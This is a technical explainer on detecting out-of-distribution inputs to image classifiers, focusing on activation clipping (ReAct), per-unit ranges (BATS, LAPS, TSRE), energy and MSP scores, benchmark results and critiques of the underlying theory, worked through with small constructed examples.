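# Clipping, Pruning and Rescaling Activations to Detect Unfamiliar Inputs

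## What does a detector read from a trained network?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising when a trained model in use receives a kind of input that its training did not cover. Much of the research concerns image classifiers. Developers train a neural network on labelled photographs from a fixed list of classes, and the network then assigns every image to one of those classes, with no option for "none of these". A classifier of dog breeds will therefore label a photograph of a tractor as a breed, and it may give that breed a high probability.

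Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed images of random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits. The network gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, describe confident errors on unfamiliar inputs as frequent in modern models, and mention the case of a foreign, possibly allergenic material on a food-sorting line.

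An in-distribution (ID) input is of the kind found in the classifier's training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from outside the training distribution, here usually from a class the classifier never learned. An image's class matters more than its appearance. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *OpenOOD v1.5* that a blurred photograph of a dog is still ID for a classifier with a dog class. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) apply a strict version of this rule: an OOD image may not contain an object from any class the classifier learned, even in the background.

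A detector adds the "none of these" answer that a classifier lacks. It computes a score S(x) for an input x and compares it with a threshold λ. If S(x) is at least λ, the system accepts the input and uses the classifier's answer. Otherwise it abstains and, depending on the application, may also call a human or steer towards a safe state. Operators rarely know what unfamiliar inputs will arrive, so they usually set λ using ID data alone, commonly at the value that accepts 95% of ID inputs.

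Post-hoc methods do all this without retraining the network, so they are easy to try on any trained classifier whose internal values can be inspected.

### From activations to a score

A neural network transforms an image through a sequence of layers. Each layer consists of units, and a unit's value for a given input is its activation. The penultimate layer is the last hidden layer, just before the output. In ResNet-18, a small image network, it has 512 units. Many networks end this layer with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero, so the activations are rectified, meaning they cannot be negative.

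The output layer turns the list of activations, a, into one number per class, the logit. It does so with a table of output weights W, which has one row per class and one column per unit, and a list of constants b, the biases:

z = Wa + b

The logit of class k is a weighted sum of the activations plus the bias b_k, where each weight links one unit to class k. With 512 units and 100 classes, W has 51,200 weights.

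Logits can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one, by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total. The simplest score is the largest of these probabilities, the maximum softmax probability (MSP):

MSP = exp(z_max) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Here K is the number of classes and z_max is the largest logit. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed MSP as a baseline. It can work even when its values are misleading, because detection depends only on how the inputs rank. In their experiment, noise images received an MSP of 91% on average, but real digits tended to score higher, and a randomly chosen digit outscored a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time.

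The energy score keeps the denominator of the softmax and drops the division:

energy score = log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) introduced the energy score for this purpose in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. They define energy with the opposite sign, so the score is the negative energy, and a higher score means the input is more likely ID. The score is close to the largest logit, and slightly above it when other logits are nearly as large. The logarithm of MSP equals the largest logit minus the energy score, so MSP depends only on the gaps between logits, while the energy score also depends on their overall level.

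Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They gave it one image from CIFAR-10 and one from SVHN, a collection of house numbers. MSP barely differed between them, at 1.0 for the familiar image and 0.99 for the unfamiliar one, while the energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

They also give a theoretical reason for preferring energy: training raises the logit of the correct class, and with it the energy score of ID inputs. This argument is incomplete because the training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, which don't change if every logit rises by the same amount. The loss therefore doesn't directly fix the overall logit level that the energy score reflects, so an unfamiliar input can have a high level for reasons unrelated to any class.

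A more basic objection applies to both scores. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that such detectors test whether an input produces atypical features or unconfident predictions, not whether it comes from a different distribution. If an unfamiliar image produces the same activations as a familiar one, any score computed from those activations will be the same for both.

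### How to count a detector's errors

Suppose 20 ID inputs have the scores 1, 2, 3, ..., 20, and five OOD inputs have the scores 0.5, 1.5, 6.5, 8.5 and 10.5. A threshold of 2 accepts 19 of the 20 ID inputs, or 95%. The share of OOD inputs accepted at this threshold is the FPR95, and lower is better. Here the threshold accepts three of the five OOD inputs, so the FPR95 is 60%.

AUROC uses no threshold. It is the chance that a random ID input scores above a random OOD input, so random scores give 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The 20 ID and five OOD inputs form 100 pairs. The OOD input with score 0.5 ranks below all 20 ID inputs, the next one below 19, and the remaining three below 14, 12 and 10. So 75 of the 100 pairs are ordered correctly, and the AUROC is 75%.

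AUROC and FPR95 don't always improve together. If the highest OOD score fell from 10.5 to 2.5, AUROC would rise to 83% but FPR95 would stay at 60%, because that input would still pass the threshold. This also happens in practice. When Liu and colleagues replaced MSP with energy on the CIFAR-10 network, average FPR95 over six OOD test sets fell from 51.04% to 33.01%. On SVHN alone, FPR95 fell from 48.49% to 35.59%, but AUROC worsened slightly, from 91.89% to 90.96%.

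The false positive rate also depends on which class is called positive. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, so their false positive rate is the share of ID inputs that the detector rejects when it catches 95% of OOD inputs. In the count above, the detector would have to catch all five OOD inputs and would reject ten of the 20 ID inputs, giving 50% instead of 60%. AUROC is the same under either convention.

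Neither measure accounts for how rare unfamiliar inputs are. If ten of 1,000 inputs are OOD, a detector with an FPR95 of 40% would reject six of them, along with about 50 familiar inputs. Whether that is tolerable depends on the consequences of rejecting an input.

### The two ImageNet test suites

Most of the evidence on activation shaping comes from classifiers trained on ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Having this many classes makes detection hard. Huang and Li (2021), in *MOS*, trained one architecture on growing subsets of ImageNet and found that the FPR95 of MSP rose from 17.34% with 50 classes to 76.94% with all 1,000.

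Huang and Li also assembled a suite of four datasets, and many later methods became known for their results on it. The suite consists of images from iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures. Huang and Li hand-picked classes from the first three to avoid overlap with ImageNet and used Textures whole. The other recurring suite is OpenOOD v1.5, from Zhang and colleagues, which separates near-OOD sets, whose inputs closely resemble the training classes, from far-OOD sets, whose inputs plainly differ. The first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), separated the sets by content. Near sets differed from the training data only in meaning, while far sets also had an obviously different visual domain. This distinction is hard to make for ImageNet, which has 1,000 varied classes, so Zhang and colleagues grouped the sets for ImageNet by how hard they were for detectors.

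| Test set | Content | Images | Four-dataset suite | OpenOOD v1.5 | Share showing an ImageNet class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 110 plant classes | 10,000 | yes | far | 2.5% |
| SUN | 50 nature-related scenes | 10,000 | yes | no | no figure |
| Places | 50 scene categories | 10,000 | yes | no | 59.5% |
| Textures | 47 kinds of pattern | 5,640 | yes | far | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O | varied photographs | 17,632 | no | far | 4.9% |
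| SSB-hard | 980 classes from a larger ImageNet | 49,000 | no | near | 41.6% |
| NINCO | 64 hand-checked classes | 5,879 | no | near | removed by hand |

The last column comes from Bitterwolf and colleagues, who inspected 400 random images from each of the older sets and left out unclear cases. More than half of the Places images contained an object from an ImageNet class, such as the hay in its hayfield images. The benchmark counts a detector as wrong when it correctly accepts such an image. This penalises strong classifiers most, because they recognise ImageNet objects even in the background. In response, Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO and inspected every image in it.

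MSP and energy perform modestly on a standard ResNet-50. On the four-dataset suite, *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) reports an average FPR95 of 66.95% with MSP and 58.41% with energy. On OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues found that energy had a higher AUROC than MSP on the far sets (89.47% against 85.23%) but a slightly lower one on the near sets (75.89% against 76.02%).

Larger classifiers and newer detectors have since brought some of these sets close to solved, but a detector's error rate on one set is a poor guide to its error rate on another. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) paired EVA02-L, a large classifier, with 21 post-hoc detectors and reported the best result for each set. The best FPR95 was 1.2% on iNaturalist, 16.9% on NINCO and 33.1% on SSB-hard. On the paper's own collection of 655 images, which had been mislabelled in ImageNet's validation set, the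 best detector still accepted 65.0%.

### A five-unit example

Real penultimate layers have too many units to work through by hand, so the constructed network below has only five units, two classes and no bias. It illustrates the mechanics and is not evidence about how real networks behave.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for class A | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
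| Weight for class B | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Activation, familiar input | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Activation, unfamiliar input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 |

For the familiar input, the logit of class A is 2 + 2 + 0.5 = 4.5 and the logit of class B is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, so the energy score is log(exp(4.5) + exp(1.5)) = 4.55. For the unfamiliar input, the logit of class A is 0.5 × 8 = 4 and the logit of class B is 1 + 4 = 5, so the energy score is log(exp(4) + exp(5)) = 5.31. The unfamiliar input wrongly gets the higher score, so any threshold low enough to accept the familiar input also accepts the unfamiliar one.

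Unit 5 is responsible, because it has the same weight for both classes and its activation of 8 raises each logit by 4. Without that contribution, the unfamiliar input would have logits of 0 and 1 and an energy score of 1.31. The softmax cancels any increase shared by all classes, so MSP ranks the two inputs correctly, with 0.95 for the familiar input and 0.73 for the unfamiliar one. With the pair of images from Liu and colleagues, MSP failed and the energy score worked.

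### Two places to intervene

One response to such a failure is to look for a better score. Of the 21 post-hoc detectors that Rozumnyi and colleagues compared, 17 do this, deriving a new score from the logits, the penultimate features or other internal values. The other four alter the numbers that produce the logits and then apply an energy-type score. Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call such methods "score-enhancing" because they have to be combined with a score such as energy.

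Since each logit is a sum of products of a weight and an activation, plus a bias, there are two natural places for such a change:

- Edit the activations: z = Wã + b, where ã is an altered copy of a. ReAct, which clips high activations, works here, and so do ASH and SCALE, which prune or rescale them.
- Edit the output weights: z = W̃a + b, where W̃ is an altered copy of W. DICE, which sets selected weights to zero, works here.

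In the five-unit network, editing activations could lower the 8, and editing weights could remove one or both of the 0.5s that multiply it. Changing an activation affects the logits of all classes with a nonzero weight on that unit, and the size of the change can depend on the input. A weight change can affect just one class, but it is the same for every input. With either edit, the system can classify with the original a and W and use the altered copy only for the score, so each input it accepts gets the same class as before.

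## How does clipping high activations work, and how much does it help?

ReAct lowers every activation above a fixed ceiling to that ceiling before the network computes its logits. Sun and colleagues designed it after comparing a ResNet-50's penultimate-layer activations on familiar ImageNet images and unfamiliar plant photographs from iNaturalist. The average activation was nearly the same from unit to unit for the ImageNet images but varied widely for the plant photographs, where some units had averages far above the rest and would be most affected by a ceiling.

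### The procedure

Setting up ReAct takes two steps:

1. Run ID images through the network and record their penultimate activations.
2. Choose a percentile p and set the ceiling c to the value that p% of the recorded activations fall below.

Each new input then takes three more:

3. Replace each activation a with min(a, c).
4. Recompute the logits from the clipped activations: z = W min(a, c) + b.
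5. Compute a score from these logits, usually the energy score, and compare it with the threshold.

The threshold must also be set using clipped scores, because clipping changes the scores of familiar inputs. In the ResNet-50 experiments, p was 90, so a tenth of ID activations exceeded the ceiling, which was 1.00 for all units. The layer has 2,048 units, so ReAct alters about 200 of them in an average familiar image. It improves detection only if it lowers the scores of unfamiliar inputs more than those of familiar ones.

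In the constructed five-unit network, a ceiling of 2 leaves the familiar input's activations (2, 2, 1, 1 and 0) unchanged, so its energy score stays at 4.55. For the unfamiliar input, the activation of unit 5 falls from 8 to 2. The logit of class A becomes 0.5 × 2 = 1 and the logit of class B becomes 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. The energy score falls from 5.31 to log(exp(1) + exp(2)) = 2.31, and the familiar input now ranks higher. Other ceilings give these scores:

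| Ceiling c | Familiar input | Unfamiliar input | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4.55 | 5.31 | −0.76 |
| 4 | 4.55 | 3.31 | 1.24 |
| 2 | 4.55 | 2.31 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 2.81 | 1.81 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.72 | 1.22 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

Any ceiling between zero and about 6.5 puts the two inputs in the right order. The difference is largest at 2, which is the familiar input's highest activation. A ceiling below 2 clips the familiar input as well, and at zero the inputs are indistinguishable.

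### Results on ImageNet

On the four-dataset suite, ReAct lowered the average FPR95 of a ResNet-50 from 58.41% to 31.43% and raised AUROC from 86.17% to 92.95%. The best earlier method in the comparison had an FPR95 of 56.48%. This was ODIN, which slightly perturbs each image and softens the softmax probabilities before taking the largest. The gain varied a great deal between test sets:

| Test set | FPR95, energy | FPR95, energy with ReAct | Reduction in points |
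|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 55.72% | 20.38% | 35.34 |
| SUN | 59.26% | 24.20% | 35.06 |
| Places | 64.92% | 33.85% | 31.07 |
| Textures | 53.72% | 47.30% | 6.42 |

Textures had the lowest error rate of the four before clipping and the highest afterwards.

Later tests on the same architecture and suite found averages similar to the original. *Catalyst* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) reports a drop from 57.48% to 30.77%, and *TSRE* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2025) reports 32.68% with ReAct. Results on individual test sets vary more. *TSRE* reports 41.42% for Textures, about six points better than the original figure, and 29.60% for SUN, about five points worse.

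ReAct helps less with unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training classes. On OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 93.67% for ReAct on the far-OOD sets for ImageNet, about four points above energy alone. On the near-OOD sets, ReAct's AUROC was 77.38%, an improvement of 1.5 points.

### Choosing the ceiling

Sun and colleagues also measured how the results depend on the percentile, again averaging over the four test sets:

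| Percentile p | Ceiling c | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| no clipping | none | 58.41% | 86.17% |
| 99 | 2.25 | 44.57% | 90.45% |
| 95 | 1.50 | 35.39% | 92.39% |
| 90 | 1.00 | 31.43% | 92.95% |
| 85 | 0.84 | 34.08% | 92.05% |
| 80 | 0.72 | 41.51% | 89.54% |
| 65 | 0.50 | 74.62% | 74.14% |
| 10 | 0.06 | 74.70% | 57.55% |

Clipping the top 1% of activations removes about half as much error as the best setting does. Setting the ceiling too low does more harm than setting it too high. Lowering it from 1.00, the best setting, to 0.50 makes the detector much worse than it is with no clipping.

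A low ceiling does this damage because familiar inputs also depend on high activations. A classifier recognises a class by strong responses in particular units, and these responses raise the energy score. As the ceiling falls, strong and moderate responses become equal. At p = 10, nine in ten ID activations equal 0.06, and the network classifies only 1.22% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 75.08% without clipping.

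As the clipping ceiling drops, detection fails well before classification does. At p = 65, the clipped network still classifies 67.14% of images correctly, but its energy score detects unfamiliar inputs poorly. This is probably because classification depends only on the order of the logits, while the energy score depends on their size, which a low ceiling compresses.

Sun and colleagues did not know which unfamiliar inputs would arrive, so they chose p using images of pure noise. They drew every pixel from a normal distribution and took the percentile with the lowest FPR95. This gave p = 90, which was also the best of the seven values in the table on real photographs. Hassan and colleagues instead add noise to familiar photographs. Noise is a reasonable substitute for the plant photographs because both trigger high activations. It may be a worse guide for near-OOD inputs, whose activations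 can be much more like those of familiar inputs.

### Smaller gains on other data

The gain is much smaller for networks trained on CIFAR-10. Sun and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 on six OOD sets with p still at 90, and average FPR95 fell only from 35.60% to 32.91%. Clipping made detection worse on two of the six sets, most of all on LSUN-Crop, a set of cropped scene photographs, where FPR95 rose from 10.19% to 16.99%. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the average fell further, from 71.93% to 59.61%.

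The reduction is about 3 points with ten classes, 12 with 100 and 27 with ImageNet's 1,000. The number of classes may not be the cause of these differences, since the ImageNet network is also larger and works on more detailed images.

ReAct performs weakly on CIFAR-10 in the retests, but the results vary. Hassan and colleagues found a somewhat larger drop in FPR95, from 35.50% to 29.76%. Zhang and colleagues found that ReAct did slightly worse than plain MSP, with an AUROC of 87.11% against 88.03% on near-OOD sets and 90.42% against 90.73% on far-OOD sets. The far-OOD difference is smaller than the 1.41-point spread reported for ReAct's result.

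There is little evidence on clipping outside photography, and it is not encouraging. *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) applied ReAct to networks that classify brain signals from people imagining movements. With the ceiling at the 90th percentile, only one combination of detection method and dataset showed a significant improvement, and that improvement was small.

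### BATS: a separate range for each unit

A single ceiling ignores differences between units. With a ceiling of 1, a unit that rarely exceeds 0.2 can reach 0.9 without being clipped, while a unit that often reaches 1.5 loses a third of its value when it does. *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proposes BATS, a method that gives each unit its own range.

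BATS relies on batch normalisation, a common step in image networks that rescales each unit's values. Over the training data, a unit's rescaled values have a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the trained network stores both numbers. BATS limits each value to the range

μ − rσ to μ + rσ

where r is a setting that controls the width. It can read the ranges directly from the network, whereas ReAct has to collect activations from ID images first.

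BATS also differs from ReAct by clipping activations from below as well as above, and by doing so before the ReLU. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the lower limit matters only for units where it is above zero. BATS raises unusually low values in those units, and is equivalent in the rest to ReAct with a separate ceiling for each unit.

Zhu and colleagues argue that classifiers handle extreme values badly because such values are rare in training. They describe the choice of r as a trade-off between variance and bias. A narrower range makes the scores of ID inputs less scattered, which should make it easier to set a threshold, but it also distorts the activations. If a unit's values follow a normal distribution and its lower limit is below zero, clipping reduces its mean activation by

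σ[φ(r) − r(1 − Φ(r))]

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative distribution function. With r = 1.25, the setting for ResNet-50, the mean falls by 0.05σ and the value before the ReLU keeps 66% of its variance. With r = 0.4, the mean falls by 0.23σ and only 13% of the variance remains. At r = 0 every input would produce the same activations.

The derivation explains why a range can be too narrow, but not which range is best, because it covers only ID inputs and the best range also depends on how OOD inputs respond to clipping. Its assumption that activations are normally distributed is also doubtful, as Gao and colleagues found that the activations of many units are strongly skewed.

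In the original tests on ResNet-50, BATS had an average FPR95 of 27.11%, against 32.22% for ReAct and 58.16% for energy alone. Most of its lead over ReAct came from Textures, ReAct's weakest set, where BATS had an FPR95 of 38.90% and ReAct had 51.31%. On Places the two methods were almost equal. Zhu and colleagues replaced the ReLU with a smooth approximation in these networks, so their figures aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

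Gao and colleagues later compared both methods with two successors. The table gives average FPR95 on the four-dataset suite:

| Method | ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy alone | 58.41% | 58.59% | 62.39% |
| ReAct | 32.68% | 41.18% | 50.18% |
| BATS | 30.16% | 41.90% | 53.11% |
| LAPS | 23.68% | 29.05% | 34.99% |
| TSRE | 20.85% | 26.29% | 27.60% |

BATS still does slightly better than ReAct on ResNet-50 but slightly worse on the other two networks, so using separate ranges doesn't guarantee an improvement. One difficulty is that r needs adjusting for each network. Zhu and colleagues used 1.25 for ResNet-50 and 0.4 for MobileNet-v2.

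He, Yuan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Exploring Channel-Aware Typical Features for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that using the same r for every unit, as BATS does, makes the range too tight for some units and too loose for others. Their method, LAPS, adjusts the width for each unit according to how its mean and standard deviation compare with the averages over all units. TSRE, from Gao and colleagues, also takes into account how well a unit separates the classes, how active it is and how skewed its activations are.

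These refinements lower the average FPR95 considerably, but they don't lower it on every test set. On Textures, LAPS had an FPR95 of 41.49% with ResNet-50, compared with 32.62% for BATS. The refinements also add settings to tune. Gao and colleagues chose the TSRE values that performed best in their own sensitivity analysis, so TSRE's lead could shrink on data they didn't use to choose them.

Hassan and colleagues improve on ReAct by keeping its single ceiling, rather than using a more elaborate range, and changing the score. They multiply ReAct's energy score by the sum of the input's activations, which they first clip at a separate ceiling. On ResNet-50, this lowered average FPR95 from 30.77% to 17.02%.

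### Why clip only the last hidden layer?

A ResNet-50 processes an image in four stages, and the penultimate activations are averages of the last stage's output. Both Sun and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues tried clipping at the end of other stages, with these effects on average FPR95:

| Where clipping takes place | ReAct | BATS |
|---|---|---|
| nowhere | 58.41% | 58.16% |
| stage 1 | 84.83% | 59.08% |
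| stage 2 | 76.25% | 57.62% |
| stage 3 | 63.87% | 53.84% |
| stage 4 | 31.43% | 27.11% |
| all four stages | not tested | 26.12% |

With ReAct, clipping at any of the first three stages was worse than not clipping. The same was true of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. BATS did little harm in the early stages, but Zhu and colleagues had set r to 5 in the first two. At that setting, BATS would clip fewer than one in a million normally distributed values, so its small effect there is unsurprising.

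Early stages respond mainly to edges, colours and simple textures, which familiar and unfamiliar photographs share, so clipping there does little to separate the two. Similarly, when Hassan and colleagues computed their multiplier from earlier stages of a ResNet-50, its values for ID and OOD images were too similar to be useful. Early clipping can also disrupt later layers, because they all then receive values unlike those they received in training.

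## Why do unfamiliar inputs cause extreme activations, and why does damping them help?

ReAct is based on the observation that a ResNet-50's mean activations vary much more from unit to unit for unfamiliar plant photographs than for ImageNet images. Sun and colleagues also found that the means for the plant photographs are positively skewed, extending further above their median than below it. They found the same skew with SUN, Places and Textures.

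Unfamiliarity may not be the only reason for the difference. The ImageNet images cover 1,000 classes that activate different units, so averaging smooths out the peaks of any one class. The iNaturalist images all show plants, which probably activate many of the same units. A set of ImageNet photographs showing only dogs might therefore have uneven means too, even though dogs are familiar.

### Batch normalisation as a possible cause

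Sun and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation causes the high activations. This step rescales every new value z using the mean μ_in and standard deviation σ_in stored from the ID training data:

z′ = γ(z − μ_in)/σ_in + β

Here γ and β are numbers that the network learns for each unit. A unit's rescaled values have mean β and standard deviation γ on ID inputs, whatever the unit's original scale, but their mean and standard deviation can differ on OOD inputs. Suppose a unit has μ_in = 2, σ_in = 0.5, γ = 1 and β = 0. If its values average 3.5 over a set of OOD images, their rescaled mean is 3, compared with 0 for ID images. If they average 0.5, the rescaled mean is −3. A later ReLU sets negative values to zero but leaves positive ones unchanged, which could help to explain why the activations are skewed upwards.

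To test the explanation, Sun and colleagues replaced the stored statistics with new ones estimated from a batch of OOD images. The unit means for the plant photographs became nearly constant, like those for ImageNet images, and AUROC rose on all four test sets:

| Test set | Energy alone | Energy with ReAct | Energy with OOD statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 89.95% | 96.22% | 99.59% |
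| SUN | 85.89% | 94.20% | 99.09% |
| Places | 82.86% | 91.58% | 98.32% |
| Textures | 85.99% | 89.80% | 91.43% |

The original table for this experiment appears to swap the SUN and Places labels, because its figures for energy and ReAct match the paper's main results only when the labels are switched. The table above switches them back and assumes that the last column needs the same correction.

ReAct achieves 56% to 70% of the improvement from the new statistics, and it works on a single image. Computing the new statistics requires a batch of images already known to be OOD, so no real detector could use them. Sun and colleagues therefore call the version that uses them an oracle and treat its results as an upper bound for ReAct.

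The experiment is weaker evidence about the cause. It processes ID and OOD images with different statistics, so the processing already depends on which images are OOD. Normalising a batch of plant photographs with its own statistics also removes features the photographs share, which may include those that raised their scores. The same could happen to a batch of familiar images from a few similar classes. Testing such a batch would show how much of the improvement comes from correcting a mismatch and how much from removing shared features. Sun (2023), in *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world*, a doctoral thesis that includes the ReAct work, still calls batch normalisation "one plausible explanation".

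### Extreme activations without batch normalisation

Batch normalisation cannot be the whole cause, because Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern in a network trained with weight normalisation, which rescales the weights and stores no statistics about activations. ReAct improved detection in that network too.

There is also a mathematical reason to look for a cause broader than batch normalisation. In a trained network, batch normalisation only multiplies each value by a fixed number and adds another, so engineers can merge both numbers into the weights and biases of the preceding layer. The resulting network has no batch normalisation but produces exactly the same activations. A more general explanation is that training fits all of a network's weights to ID inputs and does not directly limit how units respond to other inputs.

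For networks built from ReLUs, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved how extreme the response can become. They took an input x and multiplied it by an ever larger number α. The proof has four steps:

1. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.
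2. As α grows, the input αx eventually enters one region and never leaves it. This follows because the regions are convex and finite in number.
3. Within that region, each logit changes at a constant rate as α grows. For almost every x, one class has a higher rate than all the others, provided no two classes have the same linear function.
4. The gap between that class and the others therefore grows without limit, and its softmax probability approaches 100%.

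The theorem concerns probabilities, but similar reasoning applies to penultimate activations. Once α is large enough, each activation either grows in proportion to α or stays constant. Clipping stops all the growing activations at the same value, so the logits stop changing and the probability no longer has to approach 100%.

Real photographs can't be this far from the training data because pixel values have a fixed range, so Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. They also took images of random noise and multiplied each by the smallest α that gave a confidence of 99.9%. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the median α was 8.1, enough to push most pixels out of range. When they forced the pixels back into range, 99.9% of the images still had a confidence above 95%.

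Unfamiliar photographs had a milder effect on the same network. Its average confidence was 80.0% on SVHN's house numbers and 76.4% on CIFAR-100, compared with 94.9% on CIFAR-10 test images. The theorem shows that ReLU networks have no built-in protection against extreme responses, but it doesn't predict which photographs will cause them.

### How much clipping lowers the average activation

Sun and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why clipping helps. They show that, under certain assumptions, clipping lowers the average OOD activation more than the average ID activation, and then argue that this difference carries over to the logits.

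The model for ID inputs treats each activation as max(0, x), where x is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, so the activations follow a rectified Gaussian distribution. It uses the same μ and σ for every unit, which fits the finding that the mean activation on ID inputs is nearly constant across units.

A ceiling c changes only activations above c, and it lowers each of those by x − c. Averaging this reduction over the part of the normal curve above c gives

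σφ(d) − (c − μ)[1 − Φ(d)], where d = (c − μ)/σ

φ and Φ mean the same as in the analysis of BATS. The first term is the average of x − μ over all activations, counting those below the ceiling c as zero. The second term subtracts the distance from μ to c, multiplied by the share of activations that exceed c.

For OOD inputs, each unit has its own typical activation, and these typical values are skewed upwards. The pooled activations are then skewed as well. Sun and colleagues model them with a distribution made from two halves of normal curves that meet at μ. The lower half has width (1 + ε)σ and the upper half has width (1 − ε)σ, so a negative ε stretches the upper half. The average reduction becomes

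(1 − ε)²σφ(d′) − (1 − ε)(c − μ)[1 − Φ(d′)], where d′ = (c − μ)/((1 − ε)σ)

With ε = 0, this is the same as the ID formula. The reduction grows as σ increases or ε becomes more negative. The following values are for μ = 0.5 and c = 1:

| Spread σ | Skew ε | Mean before clipping | Reduction | Mean after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.542 | 0.042 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.823 | 0.137 | 0.686 |
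| 1 | 0 | 0.698 | 0.198 | 0.500 |
| 1 | −0.4 | 1.179 | 0.481 | 0.698 |

If the first row represents familiar inputs, clipping lowers the average three to twelve times as much for the other rows. But after clipping, the two skewed distributions still have higher averages than the familiar inputs, and the one without skew has the same average. A detector that used only the average activation would therefore not rank the familiar inputs higher. Their higher scores must also depend on which units are active and on those units' weights.

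The normal distribution also describes ID activations poorly. This can be checked against the ceilings in the ReAct experiments, each of which is a percentile of the measured activations. A rectified Gaussian that matches the 10th percentile (0.06) and the 65th (0.50) has μ = 0.40 and σ = 0.26. Its 99th percentile is 1.01, but the measured value is 2.25.

Familiar (ID) inputs also have a long tail of high activations. The measured percentiles imply that clipping at 1.00 lowers the average ID activation by at least 0.03, whereas the fitted distribution predicts a drop of only 0.001. Clipping can still remove more from unfamiliar (OOD) inputs, but the difference between ID and OOD inputs is less clear than in a model where only OOD activations are skewed.

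*Filtered Batch Normalization* (2020) reports similar outliers in VGG-16, an older image network. Most of the network's activations follow a normal distribution, but about one in 61 training batches contains values more than 14 standard deviations above the mean. A normal distribution would practically never produce values that large.

### From lower activations to a better score

The next step of the argument assumes that clipping lowers every unit's average activation by an extra amount δ for OOD inputs. The logit of class k then falls by an extra

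δ × (sum of the weights for class k)

This extra fall is positive only if the weights for the class have a positive sum. Sun and colleagues assume they do, "without loss of generality", because adding the same constant to every weight doesn't change the softmax probabilities.

This reasoning works for MSP but not for the energy score. Adding a constant t to every weight raises each logit by t times the sum of the input's activations. The softmax cancels this shared shift, but the energy score keeps it:

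new energy score = old energy score + t × (sum of activations)

The constructed five-unit network shows how much this can matter. The familiar input's activations add up to 6, and a ceiling of 2 leaves them unchanged. The unfamiliar input's activations add up to 9 before clipping and 3 afterwards. Adding a constant to all ten weights gives these energy scores:

| Constant added | Familiar input | Unfamiliar input, no clipping | Unfamiliar input, clipped at 2 |
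|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.45 | −3.69 | −0.69 |
| 0 | 4.55 | 5.31 | 2.31 |
| 1 | 10.55 | 14.31 | 5.31 |

Within each column, the softmax probabilities are the same in all three rows. With a constant of 0 or 1, the unfamiliar input wrongly has the higher score, and clipping corrects the order. With a constant of −1, the order is right before clipping, and clipping reverses it. A constant of −1 makes the weights add up to −2 for class A and −3 for class B, which violates the assumption.

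Ordinary training is unlikely to produce positive sums for every class. The gradients of the softmax loss for a unit's weights add up to zero across the classes, so the loss doesn't change the total of those weights. Training usually also includes a penalty on large weights, which shrinks this total towards zero. If the total is near zero for every unit, the sums for the classes also average about zero, so they cannot all be positive.

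Sun and colleagues note that their main experiments don't require the assumption, but report that enforcing it by adding a positive constant to the weights improves detection with ReAct. However, adding the constant creates a different detector, whose score combines energy with the sum of the clipped activations. The improvement may come from that sum, which Hassan and colleagues later found useful as a multiplier.

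Another problem is that the analysis uses the same δ for every unit, even though it starts from the observation that OOD activations vary greatly between units. Suppose a class has a weight of 1 on one unit and −0.5 on another. For OOD inputs, clipping lowers the second unit's activation by an extra 0.4 and the first unit's by no extra amount. The average extra reduction is 0.2, so the formula predicts that the logit will fall by an extra 0.1. It actually rises by 0.2, because clipping reduces the second unit's negative contribution.

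Clipping can lower the average OOD score more than the average familiar score without improving detection. Suppose two familiar inputs score 6 and 8, two unfamiliar inputs score 3 and 15, and clipping lowers only the 15, to 9. The unfamiliar average falls from 9 to 6, below the familiar average of 7. But 9 is still higher than both familiar scores, so the ranking doesn't change and AUROC stays at 50%.

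### When familiar inputs have the strongest activations

Guglielmo and Masana compared activations by rank instead of by unit. They sorted each input's activations by size, then averaged the values at each rank over many inputs. The highest of these averages is the mean strongest activation, whichever unit it occurs in. This method avoids the high peaks that unit means can show merely because similar images activate the same units.

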